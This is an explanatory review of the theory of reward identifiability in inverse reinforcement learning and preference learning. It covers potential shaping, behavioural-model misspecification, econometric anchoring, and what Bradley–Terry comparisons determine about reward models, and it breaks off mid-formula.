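# Reward identifiability and misspecified models of human behaviour: what theory since 2019 has shown and who has used it

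## What are the two problems in inferring a reward from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm infers what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or another program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, which is a rule that scores every step, and the algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. The rule for chess is short, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A rule for cleaning a table is much longer, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present IRL as the way around that difficulty. Engineers record people who do the task well, infer a reward from the recordings and train a machine on it. Economists have pursued a similar aim for decades, using statistical models to recover preferences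 from choices.

Researchers in AI alignment, who want AI systems to act on human intentions, had a further reason to be interested in inferring rewards from behaviour. Human behaviour is a record of human values, and an enormous amount of it already exists. Inferring values from it depends on two conditions, either of which can fail: the behaviour has to determine the reward, and the assumed model of how people's wants turn into actions has to be roughly right.

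### A commuter as a decision problem

Suppose a woman travels to work each morning. A direct train takes 48 minutes. Another route has one change and takes 40 minutes if she catches the connection, or 70 if she misses it. The states are the situations she can be in (at the home station, at the interchange, at the office), and the actions are the things she can do in each. At the interchange, she can walk straight to the next platform or stop for coffee. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. She catches the connection nine times in ten if she walks straight there, and one time in ten if she stops for coffee.

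A reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to each step from a state s, through an action a, to the next state s′. Let it be minus one point for every ten minutes of travel. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a point earned t steps from now counts as γ^t points today. Her policy π(a | s) is the probability with which she takes action a in state s. Mathematicians call the whole arrangement a Markov decision process, and the score of a policy in it is the expected discounted reward:

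J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer tries to infer the reward function R from a policy. The observer knows the states and actions, and usually the transition probabilities and discount factor. In practice, the observer would see only a limited sample of behaviour. Theorists often assume the observer knows the complete policy, so that any remaining uncertainty about R isn't due to a small sample.

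### The three standard behavioural models

Inferring a reward from a policy requires a rule that links the two. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this rule the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat three such models as standard because most IRL algorithms build on one of them.

The simplest is optimality. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly ever after. An optimal policy gives positive probability only to actions with the highest Q*:

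π(a | s) > 0 only if Q*(s, a) = max_b Q*(s, b)

If discounting is too weak to matter within one trip, the direct train is worth −4.8 to the commuter. The route with a change is worth −4.3, because a perfect traveller skips the coffee and needs 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 = 43 minutes on average. Under this model, she changes trains every morning.

People make mistakes, so many algorithms use Boltzmann rationality, which softens the rule:

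π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

Every action now has some chance of being chosen, and better actions have a higher chance. The number β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. The commuter takes the faster route on 62% of mornings at β = 1, on 99% at β = 10, and on about half when β is close to 0.

Maximal causal entropy (MCE) puts the randomness into the goal itself. The person maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable:

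J_MCE(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ]

Here H(π(s)) = −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s) is the entropy of the policy in state s, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, and α is the weight of the bonus. The solution is again an exponential rule, with a "soft" value in place of Q*:

Q_soft(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s′, b) / α) ]

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) / α) / Σ_b exp(Q_soft(s, b) / α)

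The difference between Q* and the soft value changes the commuter's behaviour. Q* values an action as if all later choices will be perfect. The soft value is higher for states with several options of about equal worth, where choosing at random loses little reward. Suppose the direct train offers two equally good places to sit. With α = 1, that choice adds log 2, or about 0.69 points, which is worth about seven minutes of travel. At the interchange, the only alternative to walking straight on is a coffee that delays her by 24 minutes on average, so the choice there adds less than 0.1 points. The direct train therefore has the higher soft value, and she takes it on 53% of mornings. Skalse and Abate use a choice between train routes to make the same point, that someone who knows she is prone to slips may sensibly avoid the route where a slip has worse consequences.

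Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone really values being unpredictable, and describe how econometricians reached the same exponential formula from a different assumption. In the econometricians' models, people choose optimally every time, but part of the reward (a mood, a heavy bag, rain) is visible only to the person choosing, so the choices look random to an observer. If that hidden part follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities match the MCE ones exactly.

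### Ambiguity and misspecification

Even a perfect record of behaviour can fit several rewards. For example, a man who always takes the direct train may hate the risk of being late, or he may want uninterrupted time to read. Watching him on the same line for ten more years will not show which.

The second problem is that the observer may make a false assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. A second man takes the direct train because he has never heard of the faster route. An observer who assumes that he knows the timetable and chooses well will conclude that he dislikes changing trains.

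The book-reader's case is usually called partial identifiability, which means the data determine the reward only up to some set of changes. Counting the unknowns shows why this is to be expected. With 100 states and 4 actions in each, a reward for every pair of state and action has 400 entries. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the observer is 100 numbers short however long he watches.

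Rawat and Rust give an extreme instance, in which the reward for each action in the MCE model with α = 1 is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it: R(s, a) = log π(a | s). A soft value of zero in every state is consistent with this reward, because log Σ_a π(a | s) = log 1 = 0. The future then adds nothing to the value of an action, and the exponential rule returns exactly π. For the commuter at the home station, this reward is −0.64 for the direct train and −0.75 for the other. It records only her habits and contains no minutes, so it would be a poor guide to what she would do if the railway changed the timetable. Theorems establishing exactly which rewards share a policy came later.

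The uninformed man is an example of misspecification, where the assumed behavioural model differs from the process that produced the data. Some misspecification is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology, whereas the rules that IRL algorithms use fit on one line. More data does not help here either, and it can make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

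How much these problems matter depends on what the inferred reward is for. A wrong reward is acceptable to an engineer who only wants a robot to copy a demonstration, provided the copy is good, but not to someone who wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

### How the questions stood before 2019

Ng and Russell recognised the ambiguity when they formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). For rewards that depend only on the state, they characterised all those under which a given policy is optimal. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a later summary of the paper, points out. Under that reward all policies are equally good, so any observed behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell called the surplus of solutions "degeneracy" and dealt with it by a heuristic. They used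 linear programming to choose a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out the zero reward but doesn't guarantee that the chosen reward is the one the person has.

Engineers often did not need that assurance. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. They showed that their algorithm produces a policy that scores nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This works because a learner whose behaviour shows the same features as often as the expert's earns the same total reward whatever the weights are.

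This argument can deliver at most a machine that matches the expert, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to that limit. His essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* assumes that the observer has unlimited computation and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version of the problem wide open. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine do what the person would have done, mistakes included. To do better, the machine needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which Christiano called "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

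He saw no easy way to get an error model. Writing down how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals looked to him about as hard as writing down a complete model of human behaviour. An algorithm can't learn the error model from data alone, because predictive accuracy doesn't determine which part of a decision reflects the person's goals and which part is error. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved impossibility theorems based on a version of this worry. Asking in a principled way what the human brain optimises doesn't help either, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't the reward we want to infer.

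Christiano acknowledged that simple error models work in narrow domains. He gave driving from one place to another as an example of a task they could handle, and designing a city as one they probably could not. Later results fit his view of narrow domains rather well. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But people choose roads often and fairly competently, so this success is little evidence that the same approach would work for designing a city.

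Christiano's argument would hold even with perfect data. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans considered more practical cases, where an observer misjudges what a person can do, what they know or how far ahead they plan. For example, if someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, an algorithm that assumes they have full information infers that they like walking. If someone keeps forgetting a password, an algorithm may infer that they want to reset passwords.

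They also ran a small experiment on procrastination. A simulated person, Alice, has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point whenever she does the work, finishing brings a reward of unknown size, and each day of delay lowers that reward slightly. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last day. After six days of waiting, an IRL algorithm that assumed optimal choice with some random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally finished it, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the algorithm could now explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise. A second version, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the well-documented human tendency to give extra weight to the immediate present, never assigned a high probability to Alice not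 caring. They had to think of procrastination beforehand, though, and the method does not reveal a bias that nobody has thought of.

Predictive accuracy isn't a reliable sign that the inferred reward is right, either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boredom predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal and a few small errors about how the work leads to it can easily score lower, and an algorithm that selects for accuracy will then choose the wildly wrong reward. They thought it reasonable to object that real behaviour is richer than this, and that the way someone studies, for example, reveals that an exam is coming. But they pointed to language modelling, where simple models that treated a sentence as a chain of words had long predicted text better than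 models built on its grammatical structure.

By the end of 2018 there were persuasive examples of misspecification leading to a wrong reward, but no general account of when it does. Nobody could say whether a mostly accurate behavioural model yields a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can ruin the reward. IRL on human data is workable if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward. Otherwise, advances in psychology may never make the model accurate enough.

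### The move to comparisons and language models

While these questions were open, much of the field's attention went elsewhere. In 2016 IRL was still a leading candidate for alignment. That year, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues recast it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a game in which a person actively teaches a robot what she values. Their co-author Stuart Russell was the best-known advocate of the approach. In 2017 Christiano and others trained agents on human comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned learning from feedback into a research programme, in which a reward model learns from a user's feedback and then supplies the reward for training an agent. By December 2022 Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, were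 arguing about the dangers of systems "trained in similar ways as today's most capable models", which were large neural networks. Joar Skalse, who was then finishing a doctorate on the theory of reward learning, wrote in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that few researchers worked on his questions and that people sometimes asked him whether reinforcement learning was outdated compared with language models. Skalse was recruiting when he wrote that, and none of these documents counts papers, but they all point to the same shift in attention.

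Skalse answered that imitation limits a machine to what people already know how to do, whereas optimising a reward does not, so someone eventually has to know whether the reward is right. Learning from comparisons also requires a behavioural model. Skalse points out in the agenda that a developer who trains a reward model on human labels assumes that the labels reflect the underlying reward apart from some Boltzmann noise.

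## Which rewards can observed behaviour not tell apart?

Counting unknowns shows that a policy leaves part of the reward undetermined, but not which part. Skalse and Abate identified that part for each of the three standard behavioural models, assuming the observer has unlimited data and the right model. They also asked when this ambiguity matters, since two rewards that an observer can't tell apart may serve a given purpose equally well.

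### Sorting rewards into groups

Under a given behavioural model, each possible reward function produces a policy, and rewards that produce the same policy can be grouped together. With enough data, an observer can find the group that contains the person's reward, but cannot tell from the data alone which member of the group it is.

A behavioural model is a function f that maps a reward R to a policy f(R), and two rewards R₁ and R₂ are in the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂). If the person's true reward is R*, an algorithm that fits the data perfectly finds some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = f(R*), but it cannot use the data to determine which reward in that group is R*. This limit applies to every possible IRL algorithm based on that behavioural model, however it searches.

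Whether the limit hurts depends on the use. Let g(R) be whatever somebody wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy for a robot. The use tolerates the ambiguity if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

because every member of a group then leads to the same result. A bathroom scale that rounds to the nearest kilogram is similarly good enough for a person on a diet and useless for weighing a letter.

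Skalse and Abate concentrate on using a learned reward to find the optimal policies and to recover the policy ordering, which is the ranking of all policies by their expected discounted reward J. Recovering the ordering is more demanding. It is also often more relevant, because a machine trained on a learned reward seldom reaches an optimal policy, so it helps if the reward also ranks the imperfect policies correctly.

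If a quantity cannot distinguish two rewards, nothing computed from it alone can distinguish them either. For example, a Boltzmann-rational policy depends on the reward only through the action values Q*, so no record of Boltzmann-rational behaviour can separate two rewards with the same Q*.

### Potential shaping and S′-redistribution

Two kinds of change account for all the ambiguity in noisy behaviour. Potential shaping goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng and others. Attach any number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and change the reward to

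R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A potential works like a loan at a fair rate of interest. On arriving in a state with potential 10, a person with γ = 0.9 receives an extra 9 points. She pays back 10 on the next step, and from the moment of arrival that repayment is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she stays where she is, she pays 10 and borrows 9 again, so that she is paying interest of 1 point per step. Over a whole path, the loans and repayments cancel in pairs, except for the repayment due at the start:

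Σ_t γ^t ( γ Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ) = −Φ(s₀)

Every policy's score therefore changes by the same amount, since J₂(π) = J₁(π) − E[Φ(s₀)] and the person doesn't choose her starting state. The policies keep the same ranking and the same differences in score.

Skalse and Abate's other change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while the average stays fixed. R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

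Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. Go back to the commuter, and treat the route with a change as a single step. It is worth −4 to her if she catches the connection and −7 if she misses it. She catches it nine times in ten, so the average is −4.3. Now imagine a woman who rates catching the connection at −5 and missing it at +2. Her average is also −4.3, so she makes the same choices, although she enjoys missing trains. J is an average over outcomes, and the redistribution doesn't alter the average reward of any action, so every policy keeps exactly the score it had.

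Steps with probability zero drop out of the sum, so their rewards can be anything. A commuter might value being teleported to the office at a million points, and nobody could tell from her journeys. However, the equation holds only for one set of transition probabilities, so the two women could start to choose differently if the railway changed the odds of a missed connection.

### A world with two states

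A numerical example shows the effect of a potential. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "go", where "go" always leads to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9. Going from A to B earns 1 point and every other step earns 0.

The best plan is to go every time, which collects the point on every second step. If V is the value of a state under that plan, then V(A) = 1 + 0.9 V(B) and V(B) = 0.9 V(A), so V(A) = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.263 and V(B) = 4.737. Staying for one step and then following the plan is worth 0.9 times the value of the current state.

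Adding a potential of 10 at B and 0 at A changes the reward for going from A to B to 1 + 9 = 10. Staying in B now earns 9 − 10 = −1, going from B to A earns −10, and staying in A still earns 0.

| State and action | Original reward | Q* | Shaped reward | Q* after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, go | 1 | 5.263 | 10 | 5.263 |
| A, stay | 0 | 4.737 | 0 | 4.737 |
| B, go | 0 | 4.737 | −10 | −5.263 |
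| B, stay | 0 | 4.263 | −1 | −5.737 |

Shaping lowers both values in B by exactly 10 and leaves both values in A alone. The gap between going and staying is 0.526 in A and 0.474 in B under either reward. A Boltzmann-rational person responds only to these gaps, since

π(go | A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.526 β))

and the same formula holds in B with 0.474. At β = 1, she goes on 63% of her visits to A and 62% of her visits to B, whichever of the two rewards is hers.

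The two columns of rewards describe very different people. The original reward describes someone who mildly enjoys the trip from A to B, while the shaped reward describes someone who is delighted to arrive in B, finds it slightly unpleasant to be there and hates to leave. No amount of observation in this world will show which description is true. The difference also doesn't affect any decision in this world, because both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

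### What noisy behaviour fixes

Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards have the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution, or a combination of the two.

The "only if" half follows in a few lines. Suppose two rewards produce the same policy. In each state, the logarithms of the choice probabilities give the gaps between action values:

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β ( Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b) )

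The two rewards therefore agree on all the gaps, and their action values can differ only by one number per state, so that Q₂*(s, a) = Q₁*(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of the best action in each state shifts by the same number. Since the expected reward of an action is its value minus the discounted value of what comes next,

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = Q₂*(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q₂*(s′, b)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)]

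On average, then, R₂ is R₁ with potential shaping. Any difference that remains leaves the averages alone, and that is S′-redistribution.

This result explains every unknown counted earlier. With 100 states and 4 actions, the 100 numbers the observer could not determine are the potentials, one for each state. If the reward may also depend on the next state, it has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 entries instead of 400, and S′-redistribution accounts for the additional 39,600.

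Skalse and Abate then showed that two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. Any two rewards with the same Boltzmann-rational policy therefore have the same policy ordering, so an observer who has found the right group can rank all policies correctly with any reward in it. An observer who knows β can also work out the scale of the reward from Boltzmann-rational behaviour, although the ranking doesn't depend on scale. In the two-state world, doubling the reward leaves the ranking unchanged, but at β = 1 the person goes on 74% of visits to A instead of 63%.

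The same theorem holds for maximal causal entropy (MCE) behaviour. The proof carries over because, as with the maximum above, subtracting Φ(s) from the value of every action in s subtracts Φ(s) from the soft value of s. The reward that Rawat and Rust constructed, which gives each action the logarithm of its own probability, also belongs to the person's group, because it is the true reward shaped with the soft value as its potential. In the two-state world with α = 1, an MCE person goes 63% of the time in A and 61% of the time in B. The logarithms give rewards of −0.46 for going and −1.00 for staying in A, and −0.49 and −0.95 in B. In this world, these rewards rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

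Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity of these two models unproblematic, provided that the person behaves as the model assumes and the reward is used in the environment where it was learned. This also requires unlimited data, which is a strong condition. Suppose that staying in B carries a penalty of 100 points instead of none. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 then stays in B about twice in every 10^44 visits. Her choice probabilities would in principle distinguish a penalty of 100 from one of 200, but nobody would ever see her stay, so the observer would learn only that she strongly prefers to leave.

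### What optimal behaviour fixes

A person who always chooses perfectly never stays in B at all, whether staying costs 100 points, one point or nothing. Skalse and Abate describe the resulting ambiguity as follows. R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ if and only if there is some function ψ, giving one number per state, such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γ ψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. To build such a reward, choose any value ψ(s) for each state. Set the rewards of the best actions so that they achieve these values, and let every other action fall short by as much or as little as you like.

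This freedom is enough to change the policy ordering. Under the original reward in the two-state world, someone who starts in A, goes to B and stays there for ever scores 1, while someone who never leaves A scores 0. If each stay in B loses 100 points, the first score falls to −899 and the second remains 0. The ranking of these two imperfect policies reverses, even though the optimal policy under both rewards is to keep going. Skalse and Abate proved that optimal behaviour does not determine the policy ordering in any environment except one with a single state and two actions. There, either one action is better or the two tie, and seeing which actions are optimal shows which case holds.

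Observed behaviour reveals which policies are optimal only if the person sometimes takes every optimal action. Suppose she cares about nothing, so her reward is zero everywhere, and she happens always to go rather than stay. Her behaviour is optimal and identical to that of someone who earns a point for each trip from A to B, yet every policy is optimal for her and only one is optimal for the other person. An observer who can't assume that people sometimes take every optimal action can't tell the two apart, which is why Ng and Russell's set of solutions in 2000 includes the zero reward. If the observer knows that she uses every optimal action, the zero reward is ruled out, because under it she would sometimes stay.

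Imperfect behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward than flawless behaviour. If a person makes worse mistakes less often, the frequency of each mistake shows how bad that alternative is, whereas flawless choices show only which action is best. This advantage depends entirely on the mistakes following the assumed formula.

### The economists' version

Economists had proved much of this by 2002. Their models of sequential choice give the same choice probabilities as the MCE model, so a theorem about one applies to the other. Rawat and Rust credit several papers with showing that choices alone don't determine the reward, among them one by Hotz and Miller in 1993, one by Rust himself in 1994 and one by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, attributes the exact result to Magnac and Thesmar. They assumed known transition probabilities, a known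 discount factor and a reward R(s, a) that doesn't depend on the next state. Two such rewards then produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by

Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

for some potential Φ. That is potential shaping with the sign of the potential reversed. Apart from the next-state rewards, it is Skalse and Abate's theorem on MCE behaviour, 22 years earlier. Their own review of work on ambiguity begins with Ng and Russell and goes on to other papers on IRL.

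Economists also had a standard way to choose one reward from the group. They assume that in each state the reward of one action, the "anchor", is known. In Rust's model of a bus company deciding when to replace an engine, the anchor is replacement, because the price of an engine is known. Kang gives a proof that this is enough. With α = 1 and an anchor reward of zero, the soft value V satisfies

V(s) = γ E[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s)

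where the expectation is over what follows the anchor action. The unknown rewards don't appear in this equation, and it has exactly one solution.

In the two-state world, staying can serve as the anchor. The MCE person stays in A with probability 0.368, whose logarithm is −1.00. This means V(A) = 0.9 V(A) + 1.00, so V(A) = 10.0. The same calculation gives V(B) = 9.49. The value of going from A is V(A) plus the logarithm of the probability of going, or 10.0 − 0.46 = 9.54. Subtracting the discounted value of B, 0.9 × 9.49 = 8.54, leaves a reward of 1.00 for going from A. The same steps give a reward of 0 for going from B, and both rewards are correct.

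Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, meaning that it doesn't restrict the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions fit the example. If the person's true reward were the shaped one, in which staying in B costs a point, the anchor method would still return 1 for going from A and 0 for everything else. That answer would fit her behaviour perfectly, but every number except the reward for staying in A would be wrong. Because the anchor always produces a reward that fits, a good fit is no evidence that the anchor is right. The anchor has to come from outside knowledge, such as an invoice for a bus engine, and there is no such record for most of what people care about.

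### Machine learning from 2018 to 2026

In machine learning, Fu and others tried in 2018 to have an algorithm separate the reward from the potential. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from a learner's, and gives the classifier's score the form

g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

in the hope that g will hold the reward and h the potential. Kang works out what this achieves. When training succeeds completely, the score as a whole equals log π(a | s), the logarithm of the expert's choice probability, and an economist could have read that off the data without a classifier. Splitting the score correctly into reward and potential takes further conditions. The reward must depend on the state alone, each action must have a certain outcome, the states must be suitably connected and covered by the data, and the training must reach its exact solution. If any of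 these fails, the ambiguity returns.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) fully described the ambiguity for entropy-regularised problems, the family that includes the MCE model. Like the economists, they assumed that the reward depends on the state and action but not on the next state, and they arrived at the same potentials for a single environment. They also showed how to reduce the ambiguity. Observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. They also gave necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a reward that stays the same over a limited number of steps, and a reward that doesn't depend on the action. They describe these conditions as generalising recent results by Fu and others and by Kim and others (2021).

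Kang gives the condition for rewards that depend on the state alone. Such a reward is determined up to a constant if every non-constant potential changes it by an amount that depends on the action. Suppose the state includes the day of the week. Friday follows Thursday whatever a person does, so a potential that depends only on the day changes the reward by the same amount for every action, and behaviour can't show whether she likes Fridays. The two-state world does meet the condition, because "stay" and "go" lead to different states.

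The restriction can be false even when the condition is met. If reward depends only on the state, then in A going is better than staying exactly when B is the more valuable state, in which case going is worse than staying when the person is in B. The person in the example prefers to go in both states, so no state-only reward fits her. Here the data would reveal the mistake, whereas no data could reveal a wrong anchor. The conflict could be much harder to notice in a richer environment.

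In 2023, Metelli and others extended the results of Cao and colleagues to environments with constraints and to bonuses other than entropy, and studied how much data the task requires. A year later, Skalse and Abate brought the three standard models together. They added results on ambiguity for the Boltzmann-rational model, which they say no earlier work had covered, and for rewards that depend on the next state. Allowing rewards to depend on the next state makes a difference only when the transition probabilities change, because in a fixed environment one can always replace such a reward with its average. Skalse and Abate also supplied the sorting method, which applies to data other than policies, such as human comparisons.

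Skalse and Abate's theorems all assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't cover a car with a continuous position, speed and steering angle. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) ext
ends the identifiability results to Borel spaces, which include such cases, assuming an entropy bonus and a fixed number of steps. Most of the paper concerns the speed of learning. It proves that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

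The 1/n rate describes how fast an algorithm closes in on the right group of rewards; it doesn't mean that more demonstrations shrink the group. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the error by how sharply the quality of the fit responds to each change in the weights. If a change leaves the policy as it was, the fit doesn't respond, so the change adds nothing to the error. They also show that searching for the best-fitting reward among the logarithms of policies is equivalent to fitting a policy directly to the demonstrations. With no restriction on the reward, an IRL algorithm may merely copy the behaviour and express it as a list of rewards.

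## What do human comparisons reveal about the reward?

Human comparisons reveal only part of the reward. To collect them, a developer shows someone two manoeuvres by a robot, or two answers from a language model, and asks which is better. The developer then uses many such choices to train a reward model, a network that gives higher scores to the options people prefer.

### The Bradley–Terry model

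To turn choices into rewards, most developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If options A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0 means that people pick A half the time, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 5 more than 99%. The formula also works in reverse:

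r_A − r_B = log( P / (1 − P) )

If people pick A 73% of the time, the gap must be 1. The developer trains a reward model by adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. When the options are trajectories (sequences of steps), the total discounted reward G replaces r, and the gap is multiplied by a factor β that accounts for how careful the judges are.

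### Why mistakes help

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited comparisons of this kind determine about the reward. The paper also contains earlier versions of the theorems on optimal and noisy behaviour, and groups rewards in the same way.

Suppose a person compares pieces of trajectory of any length, including an empty piece with no steps in it. The empty piece earns 0, so comparing it with a single step gives the reward of that step directly:

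R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log( P / (1 − P) )

where P is the probability of preferring the step to nothing. These comparisons determine the reward of every step that can happen. However, it isn't obvious what a person would make of being asked to compare a train journey with nothing at all. If she compares only complete trajectories from a starting state, her choices fix all the total rewards up to one shared constant. The reward function is then open to potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and to any change in steps that nobody can reach.

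Neither result includes S′-redistribution, so comparisons can distinguish some rewards that behaviour cannot. Of the two commuters who behave alike, one rates catching the connection at −4 and missing it at −7, while the other rates them at −5 and +2. At β = 1, the first prefers a caught connection to a missed one 95% of the time, while the second nearly always prefers the missed one. Comparisons reveal this difference because they present each outcome separately.

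Suppose the first commuter never makes a mistake when she compares outcomes. She ranks the caught connection (−4) above the direct train (−4.8) and the direct train above the missed connection (−7). A third woman, who rates a missed connection at −20 and the other outcomes the same, gives the same ranking, so no number of error-free comparisons between these outcomes can tell the two women apart. But if the chance of missing the connection is 10%, they should take different routes. The route with a change is worth −4.3 to the first woman, who should take it, and −5.6 to the third, who should take the direct train.

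If the first and third women both make mistakes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the first picks the missed connection over the direct train in about one in ten comparisons, and the third in about one in four million. Mistakes make comparisons more informative about the reward, just as they make behaviour more informative.

Skalse and colleagues proved bounds on how much about the reward remains undetermined after flawless comparisons of trajectory pieces. The scale of the reward is always undetermined. In some environments, the comparisons determine everything else except the rewards for impossible steps, because ties reveal the relative sizes of rewards. For example, if one large reward is exactly as good as two small ones in a row, the tie fixes their ratio. In other environments, the reward can be changed in any way that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at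 zero, and it will still fit the comparisons. Such changes can alter the optimal policy, so flawless comparisons are not always enough even to find the best behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues emphasise that here too the mistakes have to follow the assumed formula. A bored judge might pick the worse option 10% of the time, however much worse it is. An observer who assumes the Bradley–Terry formula would then infer a gap of 2.2 points for every pair, even if the difference is trivial in one pair and enormous in another.

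Comparing gambles avoids this dependence. Suppose the first commuter is indifferent between the direct train and the route with a change when the chance of missing the connection is 27%. Then the reward for the direct train is 27% of the way down from the reward for a caught connection to the reward for a missed one. This inference doesn't require her to make any mistakes. Skalse and colleagues use von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem to show that flawless choices between gambles over complete trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping, scale and unreachable steps.

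### One constant per prompt

For a language model, the options are two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x (the user's request). The reward model gives each a score r(x, y). Add to every score a number f(x) that depends only on the prompt. The gap stays the same:

(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + f(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine the reward only up to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If two answers to a medical question score 3 and 2, and two poems score 1 and −1, adding 100 to both medical scores fits the labels equally well. This is potential shaping in an environment where each answer is a single step from the prompt to the end of the episode. If people also compared the medical answers with the poems, only one constant would remain for the whole data set.

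The scale of the reward depends on the assumed noise. A 73% preference means a reward gap of 1 if β = 1, and a gap of 0.1 if β = 10. Comparisons alone determine only the product of β and the reward gap. Setting β to 1, as the basic formula does, measures reward in units of the labellers' noise, so more careless labelling shrinks the scores even when the labellers' preferences are just as strong.

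These results assume that the observer knows how often people prefer each answer. In practice, two answers may be compared only once. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for learning the strength of preferences, recalls a classical condition for fitting a separate score to each item, which is that a chain of recorded wins must lead from every item to every other. An answer that appears once and wins fails this condition, and its best-fitting score grows without bound. A reward model avoids the problem only because the network scores similar answers similarly. *ResponseRank* therefore treats score differences as meaningful only where similar training comparisons connect the answers or their features.

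The same limit applies to what a network can learn about features. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, comparisons can identify a parameter only if it affects reward differences. For example, if the prompt's topic adds the same amount to both answers' rewards, the labels carry no information about that amount.

### When the constant matters

The constant is harmless when a developer uses the scores to choose between answers to one prompt. It is also harmless in the usual way of training a language model on a reward model, which maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

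E[ r(x, y) ] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

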